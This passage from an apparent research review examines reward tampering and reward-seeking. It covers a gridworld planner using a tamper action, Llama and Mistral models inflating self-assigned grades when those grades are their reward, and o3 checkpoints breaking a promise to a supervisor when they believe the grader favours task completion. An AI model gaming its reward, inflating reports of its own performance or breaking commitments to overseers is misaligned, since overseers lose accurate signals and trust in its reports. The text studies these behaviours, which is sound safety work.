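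$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

When these rewards are added up over an episode, everything cancels except the first and last values of *D*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = D_0 - D_T \leq 0.75$$

The tamper action resets every need to zero. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75, and later uses recover only what the agent has lost as its needs grew again. Reaching the goal gives a separate reward of up to 1.

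Metoyer solved a simplified version exactly, on a 7×5 grid with two of the three needs. When the needs grew slowly, the planner tampered once, on its first step, and then reached the goal in 12 steps. When they grew four times as fast, it tampered twice and took 13 steps. The conditions for planning, channel and reach all held, because the planner maximized predicted reward, its model included the tamper action's effect, and it could use that action at any time. But tampering alone yielded less reward than the task, and the planner could do both.

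When needs grew slowly, tampering was worth only 0.012 more than the best route without tampering, and a penalty of just over 0.011 per press was enough to stop it. A penalty of that size would make no difference against the blue tile's reward.

Metoyer's learning agent did not behave as well as the planner, and it rarely solved the full-sized task when tampering carried no penalty. Yet in one set of slow-growth runs, it tampered on only about 6% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent acting at random. With a penalty of 0.1 per tamper action, it solved the task in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 it did so in only three. A calculation showing that tampering isn't worthwhile is therefore reassuring about an exact planner, but much less so about a system that learns by trial and error.

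### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a much simpler way to control their reward. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- Control: an external score of the answer determined the reward.
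- Honest: the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still came from the external score.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was its reward.

The model graded itself with the same prompt in both Honest and Selfgrade. If grades rose only in Selfgrade, the reason had to be the model's control over its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest.

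The inflation of 0.55 is hard to interpret because Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so a model that grades it highly isn't necessarily overconfident. The difference of 0.37 between Selfgrade and Honest is a better measure of how much control over the reward added to the inflation. Separating the grade from the reward removed that part.

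The low accuracy in Selfgrade needs careful interpretation because the models had little training signal for accuracy. A correct answer earned extra reward only if the model happened to give it a higher grade. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so inflating grades was compatible with doing the task, as it was for Metoyer's planner.

Two of the four conditions clearly held. The model could tamper just by writing a higher number, and doing so increased its reward because the grade was the entire reward. The study provides no evidence about the other two conditions. Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE, which makes an output more likely when its reward is above the recent average. A model that sometimes writes 0.9 instead of 0.6 will come to write 0.9 more often, even if it does not represent the link between the grade and its reward. Turner's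 account predicts the same thing. A model did gain control of its reward signal, but its behavior resembles the Q-learner's habit more than AIξ's planned walk to the tile.

Africa and Ting suggest that separating grades from reward might not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could inflate its grades for another reason, such as to persuade people to deploy it. They tested only two fairly small models, neither of which had to discover a complicated way of tampering.

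### Changing beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a more direct test for planning and knowledge of the reward channel. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

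The experiment used checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. One copy of a late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and it broke the promise 87% of the time. Another copy had learned the opposite and broke it 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the late result, because both copies started with the same habits. The model's behavior depended on what it believed about the grader, and that dependence grew during reinforcement learning.

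This is much better evidence for the planning condition than a rising reward curve, but it doesn't show that the model compares predicted rewards as ρUCT does. It also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or wants it in order to protect some other goal.

The model in the promise task could produce answers that the grader scored highly but could not alter the grader, so the experiment did not test reach or payoff. Letting the model also edit the grader's script would test both, especially if the researchers varied how hard the script was to find and how much reward an honest solution earned.
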